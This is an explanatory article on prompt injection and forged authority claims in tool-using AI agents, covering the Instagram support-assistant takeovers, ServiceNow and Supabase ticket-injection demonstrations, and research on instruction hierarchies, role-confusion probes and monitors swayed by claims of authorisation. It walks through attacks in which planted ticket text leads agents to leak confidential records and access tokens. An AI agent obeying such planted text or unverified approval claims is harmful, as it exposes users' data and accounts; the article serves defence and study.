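# Prompt injection and forged instructions in agents that pass user requests to privileged tools

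## From a user's request to a privileged tool

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, in which text from a less trusted source enters the model's input and the model follows it as if it came from a more trusted one. The attack does the most damage when the model is an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop and lets it call tools. Businesses put agents between the people who make requests and the programs that pay, delete, reset or disclose. Such a program is a privileged tool because it can do things the requester cannot do directly. Requests are written in ordinary language, so anyone can claim in one that an administrator sent it, that a manager agreed, or that a check has already taken place. Request text that makes such a claim falsely is a forged instruction, and an agent may pass it to the tool as fact.

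Suppose a shop has two agents and requires a manager's approval for a $120 refund. A logged-in customer asks the front-desk agent for a refund of that amount and says a manager has approved it. The front-desk agent cannot pay anyone. It is a relay agent, one that passes requests on, copied or reworded, and it sends this one to a payments agent, which can call the refund tool.

### How the text reaches the model

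A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only information that fits in that window: the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, the model's own earlier replies and whatever its tools have returned.

Software keeps these apart by giving each message a role. Four roles are common: system for the application builder's instructions, user for the person asking, assistant for the model's output, and tool for what a program sent back. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI and gives application builders a separate developer role. It ranks system above developer and developer above user, and gives assistant and tool messages no authority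 by default. The model should therefore treat a command in a web page fetched by a tool as information about the page, not as an instruction to follow.

The application sets each message's role, which identifies the channel the message came through but not who sent it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. A message in that role may come from a customer, a manager or another program.

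A tool call is also a message. The model writes it in an agreed format, and ordinary code reads it and runs the tool. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its guide to harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models. The developer message lists the available functions and their arguments. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model then writes an assistant message addressed to the weather function, with the city as a structured argument, and ends it with a special marker. When the marker appears, the software stops the model, runs the function, appends the result as a tool message and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which continues from there.

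The model receives all of this as one stream. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of the company's model library, describes how a template turns the developer's list of messages, each with its role, into a single sequence with control markers between messages. Two models trained from the same base model can use different markers. If the developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Roles work because training has taught the model to respond to the markers.

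The control markers in OpenAI's format have their own entries in the model's vocabulary, so software can prevent a customer from inserting a real marker by encoding the customer's words as plain text. The customer can still write, in plain English, that the next paragraph comes from the manager. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes role boundaries as the intended defence against prompt injection and traces that defence's failures to "role confusion", in which a model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds.

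### The refund, hop by hop

At each hop a builder has to know who delivers the message, who may authorise the refund and who can execute it.

| Hop | Who delivers the message | Who may authorise the refund | Who can execute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to front-desk agent | The customer, logged in | A manager | Nobody yet; the front-desk agent has no refund tool |
| Front-desk agent to payments agent | The front-desk agent | A manager | The payments agent, by calling the tool |
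| Payments agent to refund tool | The payments agent | A manager | The refund tool, with the shop's own payment credentials |

The request has a different sender at each hop, but the manager remains the person who may authorise the refund and never sends anything. In security terms, the manager is the principal, the person or service on whose authority an action rests. The software has to establish who the principal is outside the conversation, but here it has only the customer's word.

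The second hop makes this harder to notice. The payments agent's developer had to choose a role for messages from the front desk. If they arrive in the user role, the payments agent will give them a user's authority, even though this "user" is a program repeating what a customer said. At the third hop, the customer's sentence may disappear altogether. A refund tool might take an order number, an amount and a field for the approver, and the payments agent will fill that field from whatever text it has read. The result looks like one of the shop's own records, but the approval is based on a customer's chat message.

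The customer may be telling the truth, and a manager may have agreed to the request. An honest message and a dishonest one can be identical word for word, so careful reading cannot distinguish them. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with 135 pairs of scenarios. Within each pair, the request, document and tool stay the same while one field set by the surrounding software changes, and the model must act in one scenario and refuse in the other. When the software withholds that field, the two scenarios are identical to the model, so it can get both right only through random variation in its output.

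Some real systems withhold the user's identity and permissions from the model. Siu and colleagues traced the code of four open-source agent runtimes, the software that connects a model to chat channels and tools. None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. One of them, IronClaw, kept such an identifier internally but dropped it before the text reached the model. The existing checks were coarse, such as whether a message may reach the agent at all or whether a tool is for the owner only. OpenClaw has a reasonable justification, since its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator, but a shop with thousands of customers cannot make that assumption. The audit covers one family of projects, named after OpenClaw, and does not show how commercial platforms behave.

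### Three ways to forge an instruction

The customer who wants an undeserved $120 can misstate three different things.

A false origin is a false claim about who wrote the text, such as when the customer presents their own message as a note from the manager or a notice from the payment system. The claim contradicts the software's record of who sent the message.

In a false claim of authority, the customer doesn't hide who wrote the message but misstates what someone has permitted, such as by saying that a manager approved the request or that their account entitles them to it. Checking the sender doesn't expose the false claim, because the customer did send the message. The shop can refute it by checking its list of approvals or of what each account may do.

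A false verification is a false claim that a check took place. For example, the customer writes that the approval has been confirmed or that the identity check is complete. To refute this, someone has to check the checking system's log and find no entry. This forgery is especially awkward for a chain of agents because it gives the next agent a reason to skip the one step that would expose it.

One message can contain all three, and the differences may matter little to a model that relies only on the wording. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked eleven language models, acting as safety monitors, whether to approve actions such as giving a contractor read access to a dashboard. Only the note accompanying each action varied. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved about 40% of the risky actions when the note made no claim of authorisation, 98.5% when it stated that the action was authorised, and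 all of them when it added the word "verified". For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 24%, 60% and 61%. The bare claim raised approval on every monitor. Adding "verified" then changed approval by at most six percentage points on the nine open-weight monitors, and lowered it slightly on some of them. Those nine are small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. On these monitors, a customer who falsely claimed approval would have gained almost nothing by also claiming that it had been verified.

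### The confused deputy

People tricked privileged programs into misusing their privileges long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, from a system directory and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in that directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

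The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence to the system directory, and had no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler could not simply refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed changing whenever somebody added one. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf.

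Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and couldn't get the compiler to write to it just by knowing its name.

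The payments agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's authority to pay, but it takes the amount and the reason from someone without that authority, and its call to the refund tool doesn't show whose authority it is using. The agent's position is worse in one respect, because any sentence it reads can change its behaviour. The compiler overwrote the bills because of a file name, but no argument could have changed how it handled file names.

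### Injection and the plain lie

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, instead followed commands inside it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the trick was a security problem because developers were building products by joining a user's text to their own instruction and sending both as one string. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing and the target is the developer's instruction.

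Five months later Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a code repository and waits for somebody else's application to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service, among other systems. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that the recruiter's model treats as an order to approve the candidate. In the shop, the equivalent would be an instruction hidden in a receipt that an innocent customer uploads.

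The two forms can overlap. Greshake and colleagues also describe users who copy text from an attacker's site and paste it into the chat, so that an honest user submits hostile text in the user role. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to ask the user before taking any costly action.

A customer who writes "a manager approved this" may simply be lying. The customer is logged in, the message arrives in the user role, and the model may give it the correct priority. A system that identified the author of every sentence without error would still pay out if it took the author's word on the approval. Siu and colleagues' benchmark separates questions of authorship from questions of permission. In one group of scenarios, a document requests the action, and the right answer depends on whether the software has verified the document's author. In another,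 a verified user requests something that the session does not permit. In a third, a verified colleague's document requests an action, and the right answer depends only on the session's permissions.

A relay also blurs the line between a lie and a prompt injection. When the front-desk agent reads the customer's false claim, it is still just a lie. If that agent then writes "refund $120, manager approved" and the payments agent obeys because it trusts the front-desk agent, the lie has become a prompt injection, since text from a less trusted source now has the authority of a more trusted one.

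### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable program looks up a customer by inserting the typed name directly into a command in SQL, the usual database query language. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database delete a table. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains.

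Willison hoped language models could have the same separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs and still obeyed commands in the data. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that such a fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine handles commands and values by different processes, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data because it has a single process, which predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to put instructions first, or marking which passages are data, can make an attack harder but does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and David C thinks it quite possible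 that nothing ever will. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what its tools can do with fixed, non-AI safeguards. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported in August that the centre's later advice on agents similarly urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls.

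The refund shows another gap in the analogy. A database can treat a customer's name as inert data because it never needs to act on it, but the front-desk agent has to act on what the customer writes, because the request is the reason for the conversation. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to let "please refund $120" through as a request, and that separation would not show whether a manager had agreed to it.

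## What went wrong in three deployed systems

Instagram's account recovery in 2026 had the same gap as the shop's refund chain. A stranger made a claim in a chat, an AI assistant acted on it, and no other part of the system checked the claim against the company's records. Attackers took over as many as 20,225 accounts this way. In two 2025 cases with no known victims, researchers planted instructions in support tickets and waited for an agent with wide access to read them. One case involved ServiceNow, a platform companies use for internal help desks, and the other involved a Supabase database.

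### Instagram: a false claim of ownership

In March, Meta, which owns Instagram, announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant that could answer questions and carry out requests, including password resets (Meta, 2026). The company had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These people are harder to serve safely than the shop's customer, who had logged in, because they have not yet proved who they are.

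The security journalist Krebs (2026) described a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on Telegram. In it, a person starts a password reset for someone else's account, opens a chat with the assistant and asks it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the person uses the code to set a new password. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), Instagram's location checks did not stop the attackers, and apparently neither did a video identity check.

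Meta gave its own explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. The system at fault was High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that could email password reset links to people locked out of Instagram. Amber Hannah, a lawyer for the company, wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug "in a separate code path" meant the system did not properly check whether the address the person gave matched the one on the account. When the addresses differed, the system sent the link to the person asking instead of rejecting the request.

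In the video, the assistant attaches a new email address to the account, but in the letter, Meta describes the system sending a reset link to an address that was never on the account. Meta has published no code or logs that would show which version is correct. In both versions, the attacker supplied an email address and claimed to own the account, the assistant passed this on, and the request went through with Meta's own permission to reset passwords. The system did not check whether the address in the request matched the one on file.

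The attackers falsely claimed to own accounts rather than injecting a command. Meta's assistant was meant to take requests from anyone who opened the chat and to send reset links, so the attackers did not need to override its instructions or pass their text off as someone else's. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the attack a prompt injection at its core. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought it hardly qualified as one. The facts favour him. A locked-out owner could have sent the same request in the same words, so a filter that looks for injected commands would have found nothing. Malwarebytes relayed a report of a later attack that used hidden characters to manipulate the assistant. That would be an injection, but Meta has not confirmed it.

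#### Whose fault was it?

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the *New York Times* that some internal back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). Some commentators describe the assistant as a confused deputy. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that the assistant carried out a valid series of permitted operations for whoever was talking to it, and that a more capable model in the same position would have given away the same accounts.

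Both explanations can be true, since Hardy's compiler also worked as intended. The disagreement is about how far the fault extends. If the only fault was a broken comparison of email addresses, Meta can fix it and close this route. If Meta had given an assistant broad powers over accounts and relied on scattered code elsewhere to catch misuse, other routes may have the same flaw. Meta seems to take the second possibility seriously, since it told Nebraska it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms.

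In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but thinks that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. The incident alone does not justify so strong a conclusion. If Meta's description is right, ordinary code comparing two addresses would have stopped each of these resets, whatever the chatbot did.

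Stack Overflow's article argues that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that attackers already talk human support staff into giving them access to accounts, and that chatbots are just as eager to help. Replacing the assistant with a person would therefore have added some judgement, but the person could not have been relied on to stop the attackers.

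#### The check that held

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, protected the accounts that had it. Krebs thought that even a text-message code, a weak second factor, would probably have been enough. The hackers who released the video said that their method failed against every account with a second factor. Meta confirmed in its letter that a stranger who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

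The second factor worked because the login system required it after the reset, and nothing the attacker told the assistant could waive it. But it was optional, so Meta was relying on each account owner to have turned on the control that made up for the missing comparison.

#### How many accounts, and for how long?

Meta reported in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. It dated the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Meta might have discovered it sooner by monitoring for the same privileged action across unrelated accounts. The company has not explained what alerted it, but signs of the attack were public by then. Instructions were circulating on Telegram that weekend, and hackers had defaced the dormant Obama White House account and a senior Space Force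 official's account with pro-Iranian material. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* brought the story to the press on 1 June.

The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably accessed. The company told Nebraska, where it counted 37 such users, that the real owners may have made some of the logins.

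Some outlets gave a larger number. Android Authority's headline was *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), but the article puts the compromised accounts at roughly 20,000. The larger figure comes from internal Meta documents seen by the *New York Times*, where Isaac and Tan reported that about 34,000 accounts were affected, that hackers breached 20,000 of those, and that more than 3,500 had their user names taken and changed. They did not define "affected". The other 14,000 may be accounts where an attacker reset the password but was stopped by a second factor. That would fit the way Meta counted, but neither Meta nor the newspaper has said so. The evidence supports a figure of about 20,000 accounts taken over.

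#### The repair

On the day it found the problem, Meta disabled the support tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links it had produced. It put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told the users to reset their passwords. Meta promised not to relaunch the tool until the system checked the email address against existing account information before starting any reset. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) cites reports that takeovers continued while Instagram was alerting its users that week.

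According to the internal documents, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left its other AI support products running. It had a reason to keep them, since it credits its support agents with a 30% rise in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts last year.

Its promised repair will also block some honest users, because an owner who has lost access to the old email address will fail the new comparison just as an attacker would. Stack Overflow's alternative, having code confirm that the logged-in session belongs to the account's owner, does not help someone who cannot log in. Account recovery needs some other proof of ownership for these people, and it cannot rely on what they say in a chat.

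### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

The shop's front-desk agent passes requests to the payments agent because a developer connected the two, but on ServiceNow's Now Assist platform, an agent that cannot finish a task alone can look for another agent to help. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published an account of how its researcher Aaron Costello had used this feature against its users.

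A component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent among those that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. Agents meet both conditions by default. Now Assist groups agents into one team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel, and it marks them as discoverable when the administrator publishes them. Both language models that customers could choose at the time supported agent discovery. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without intending to.

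Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read incident tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records across a large family of tables. He then created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it followed the instructions and called the second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

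Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. Here that person was the administrator, who had asked only for a ticket to be categorised. ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the low-privileged user from reading the confidential ticket, but they allowed the agent to read it because the administrator could. The system did not check whether the administrator's request included copying the confidential ticket, or whether the author of the description could have read that ticket directly.

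In this attack, the gap in permissions was between two people, the user who wrote the ticket and the administrator who had an agent read it. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* was slightly off in describing the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, though the second agent did have more powerful tools.

This was a prompt injection, unlike the Instagram case. ServiceNow's protection against such attacks was on throughout but did not prevent it. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to mail out the contents of records.

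According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the platform was working as intended, and the company updated its documentation to make the behaviour clearer. That position has some merit, since customers control all the settings involved, as AppOmni points out, and the attack succeeds only where tools run without a person approving each action. But the defaults grouped the agents and made them discoverable, often without the customer noticing, and updating the documentation did not change those defaults.

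AppOmni advised customers to require human approval for tools that change records or send email, and to split agents into small teams so that an agent that reads untrusted text cannot call one with powerful tools. It also advised them to monitor what agents do, and on 19 November it announced its own monitoring software for Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025). This commercial interest is a reason to discount its more sweeping claims about the danger, but the test is specific enough for a customer to repeat. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products and their safety practices, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

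### Supabase: a ticket in the developer's database

Supabase provides databases for applications, and many of its customers are small teams or solo developers. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how someone could use a customer support ticket to access private data in a Supabase database through a developer's coding assistant. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the demonstration.

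The assistant was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It reached the database through Supabase's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, describes three roles. A customer could create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's agent, however, connected with a service role that is exempt from row-level security, the feature that decides which rows of a table each user may see, and could run any query on any table.

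An attacker posing as a customer put instructions in a ticket. Later the developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets. The agent read the attacker's instructions, looked up a private table of access tokens for other services, and added its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens on the support page.

Everyone involved agreed that the database had not malfunctioned. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) insists that MCP does not bypass row-level security but concedes that the agent in this case ran with higher privileges. Both statements are true, because the database enforced its rules and the rules exempted the agent's role. The mistake was to give that role to a program that reads messages from strangers. If the agent had used the support worker's role, the planted text could still have misled it, but it could not have accessed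 the token table.

Supabase first tried to make the model more careful by wrapping query results in text that discouraged it from obeying instructions found in the data. In July 2025, one of the company's engineers wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that it had begun doing this a few weeks earlier. It had also tested the change on weaker models and started encouraging customers to use a read-only mode. The engineer said the published attacks had stopped working, but called these measures mitigations, not a solution. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor replied to its messages.

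Read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the agent leaked the tokens by writing them into a ticket. Willison made the same point with his "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Read-only mode removes the third, provided the agent has no other tool that can send data. He still saw enormous risk in a read-only connection and wanted Supabase to warn its customers more plainly.

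By September Supabase had gone further than he asked. It admitted that its warnings to the model and its experiments with classifiers to detect dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It told customers never to connect an AI agent directly to production data (the live data of a running application), and to use development copies or anonymised data instead. It also advised them to keep approving each tool call by hand, though it predicted that they would tire of doing so. It planned to add access tokens limited to particular tools and data in later releases.

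The advice about production data is sound but hard for its intended audience to follow. Supabase acknowledged in the same post that many people who build software mainly by prompting an AI model have no separate development database and work directly on the live one. The company said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

### What the three failures have in common

In all three systems, the privileged call was valid when it reached the tool. Meta's assistant could start a password reset, the ServiceNow administrator could read and copy a confidential ticket, and the developer's service role could read every table. The person whose words prompted the call had none of these rights, but the tool had no rule for checking who wrote the text the agent acted on.

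The ordinary access rules worked against direct requests. ServiceNow denied the low-privileged user access to the confidential ticket, and Supabase's database limited customers to their own messages. A builder who tests only what each user can do directly will therefore find nothing wrong with either system. The builder also has to test what a user can do by writing text that a more privileged person's agent will read.

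A perfect detector of injected commands would have stopped the attacks in both support tickets but none of the Instagram takeovers. Checking what a tool call would do works against either kind of attack. Comparing email addresses would have stopped someone falsely claiming to own an Instagram account, and a narrower database role would have prevented the developer's agent from reading the tokens even after the planted text had misled it.

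### How often such attempts occur

None of the three cases yields a rate. Only the Instagram count comes from real attacks, and it covers just the apparent successes. The 20,225 accounts average at most about 460 a day over the period Meta reported, but Meta gave no daily figures, and the takeovers may have bunched at the end, when the instructions were spreading. Meta also did not disclose how many people tried and failed, or how many honest recovery requests the tool handled in the same weeks, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of requests were fraudulent or what share of the frauds succeeded.

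The public evidence on injected commands is thinner still. Stack Overflow's article says instructions hidden in content are already the dominant class of attack on agents, but gives no count to support this. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak is not evidence of safety, because a developer who asked for a list of tickets and received one might never notice that the agent had also copied a table.

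## Whether the model can tell who is speaking

A builder first has to decide how far to rely on the model to tell who wrote the text it reads. This needs no new code, because the application already gives each message a role and the model's developer has already trained it to give some roles more authority than others. That training works better than it did two years ago, but it was designed to settle conflicts between instructions, and a false claim of approval often doesn't conflict with any instruction.

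### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injection worked because models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from a user or a stranger. Their proposed ranking, which predates the separate developer role, put system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own output, and tool results last.

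To be useful, a model must follow some lower-ranked instructions. A developer's car-sales bot, for example, should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not sell the customer a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues called the first instruction aligned with the developer's and the second misaligned, and they made training examples of both. For aligned instructions, they took a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, spread the parts over messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked text were absent, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction in a web search result as misaligned. They also trained a second model to write injections that would confuse the first.

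The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also helped against kinds of attack the team had deliberately left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. But the model also refused more harmless requests on two tests of borderline cases. The team expected strong attacks to keep working, and left open whether any model could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

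GPT-3.5 Turbo is out of date, but OpenAI still trains models this way. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy exactly. The definition starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and takes the roles in order of priority. The instructions from role i define a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses. If some of the remaining responses are in Cᵢ, the model keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, it ignores that role's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

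Rewarding a model for following this rule is difficult. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), Guo and colleagues explain that a model may fail a test because the instruction was too complicated, not because it obeyed the wrong person. A model used as the grader also makes mistakes, and the model being tested can score well by refusing everything. They therefore used tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a fixed format, and added tasks in which refusing counted as failure. During training, an attacker model tested conflicting messages on the current version of the model and revised them to be harder to resist.

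Training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. On a fixed set of injections against agents, its robustness rose from 44% to 100%. The model also got better at resisting messages that contained a fake system message, the plainest form of false origin. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation.

A fixed set of attacks shows little about how well the models resist people who can learn from failure, so Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Those who succeeded on one kind of task shared a bounty, usually $510.

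| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model after training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second copy checking each answer | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model resisted more than 99% of attempts, but persistent attackers still succeeded on about one task in nine. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against a frozen copy of the model, and the attacker succeeded increasingly often as its training continued. None of the 19 kinds of task involved a payment or a tool call, so these rates are only a rough guide to how a payments agent would perform.

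### Where the ranking gives no answer

In the refund case, the developer's rule is to pay only if a manager has approved, and the customer says that one has. The two messages do not conflict. The rule allows payment if the claim is true, but the ranking does not establish whether it is. A model could therefore apply Guo and colleagues' formula perfectly and still pay on a false claim. The rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* that tool results count only as information protects against planted commands, but a false approval can mislead the model even when treated only as information.

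The same sentence can also change function from one task to the next. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same retrieved email can be plain data in one conversation and amount to an instruction to share those details in another, where the user has made a different request. In the shop, a note that a manager approved the refund is background if someone asks the payments agent to summarise the case, but a reason to pay if someone asks it to settle the case.

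Relays also have to distinguish more kinds of author than there are roles. The payments agent may read text from its developer, the front-desk agent, a customer, a manager and an uploaded receipt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five ranks, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. The builder therefore has to put several kinds of author in the same role, where the model can tell them apart only by the wording of their text.

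If the builder gives a message too privileged a role, good training makes the mistake worse. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how training teaches a model to give more influence to whatever appears under a privileged tag. A builder might put the front-desk agent's messages to the payments agent in the developer role because both agents belong to the shop. The payments agent would then be following its training correctly if it gave that same influence to a customer's words repeated in those messages.

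Models also pick up ideas about authority from ordinary writing. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as answering in English and in French. In one experiment, the system message contained the rule that should take priority and the user message contained the conflicting rule. In another, a single user message contained both rules and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Among answers that satisfied exactly one rule, GPT-4o-mini followed the system message's rule 47.5% of the time and the chief executive's 70% of the time. The figures were 14.4% and 54% for Qwen-7B, and 23.6% and 32.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

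These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle conflicts between roles better. GPT-5-Mini scored 83% to 86% on OpenAI's tests of such conflicts even before the extra training, though those tests differ from the ones Geng and colleagues used. The comparison by Geng and colleagues still matters for the refund, because a customer who mentions a manager is appealing to the kind of authority that models learned from human writing. Hu's safety monitors show a similar weakness in more recent small models.

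### Measuring which role the model perceives

Ranking roles helps only if the model keeps track of which role each passage belongs to. Ye and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token it reads. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular property in activations. A probe for roles that was trained on real conversations could learn to recognise style rather than the effect of the role tags, because users' messages tend to sound like requests and tool results tend to sound like documents.

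Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each passage of ordinary web text in five different tags in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could succeed only by finding the trace that the tag left in the activations. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness".

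They next applied the probes to text whose style and tag disagreed, marking the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. This is roughly what happens when an agent retrieves a page containing a planted command. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the four open models they studied had relied on the tags, Userness would have fallen to almost nothing. The probes had learned only what tags look like, so these models represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text that carries a user tag.

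The model also represented a token less strongly as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and inserting real system tags made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may explain the earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they grow longer. A builder who adds the rule about refunds at the end of a long prompt may therefore be putting it where it has the least effect.

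To find out whether role confusion affects behaviour, the team had an agent summarise web pages that contained a planted command to send out a secret file. They used 212 templates to vary the text around the command but kept the command itself the same. Only 24% of the templates claimed that the command came from the user, but these made up the entire top 5% by Userness. Claiming that the command came from the user had pushed it towards the state that a real user tag produces. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% of the time in the highest.

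Wording that raises Userness might also make the model obey for some other reason, so this does not quite prove that role confusion is the cause. But Userness predicted an attack's success even among templates that claimed the same role, so the claimed role alone does not explain the pattern. The paper's own attack, which imitates a model's private reasoning, succeeded about 60% of the time against six OpenAI models from 2025 on which the standard attacks almost always failed.

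#### Newer models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. The probe measured how closely untrusted text resembled system text rather than user text. For each model, they used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs, and compared the probe's scores for injections that worked and those that failed.

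The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.802 and 0.757 on Gemma. Successful injections therefore scored as more like system text than failed ones, as Ye and colleagues' account would predict, although the difference on Gemma was small. A different measure tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted task. It picked out successful attacks better on both models, with scores of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, so role confusion is probably only part of the explanation.

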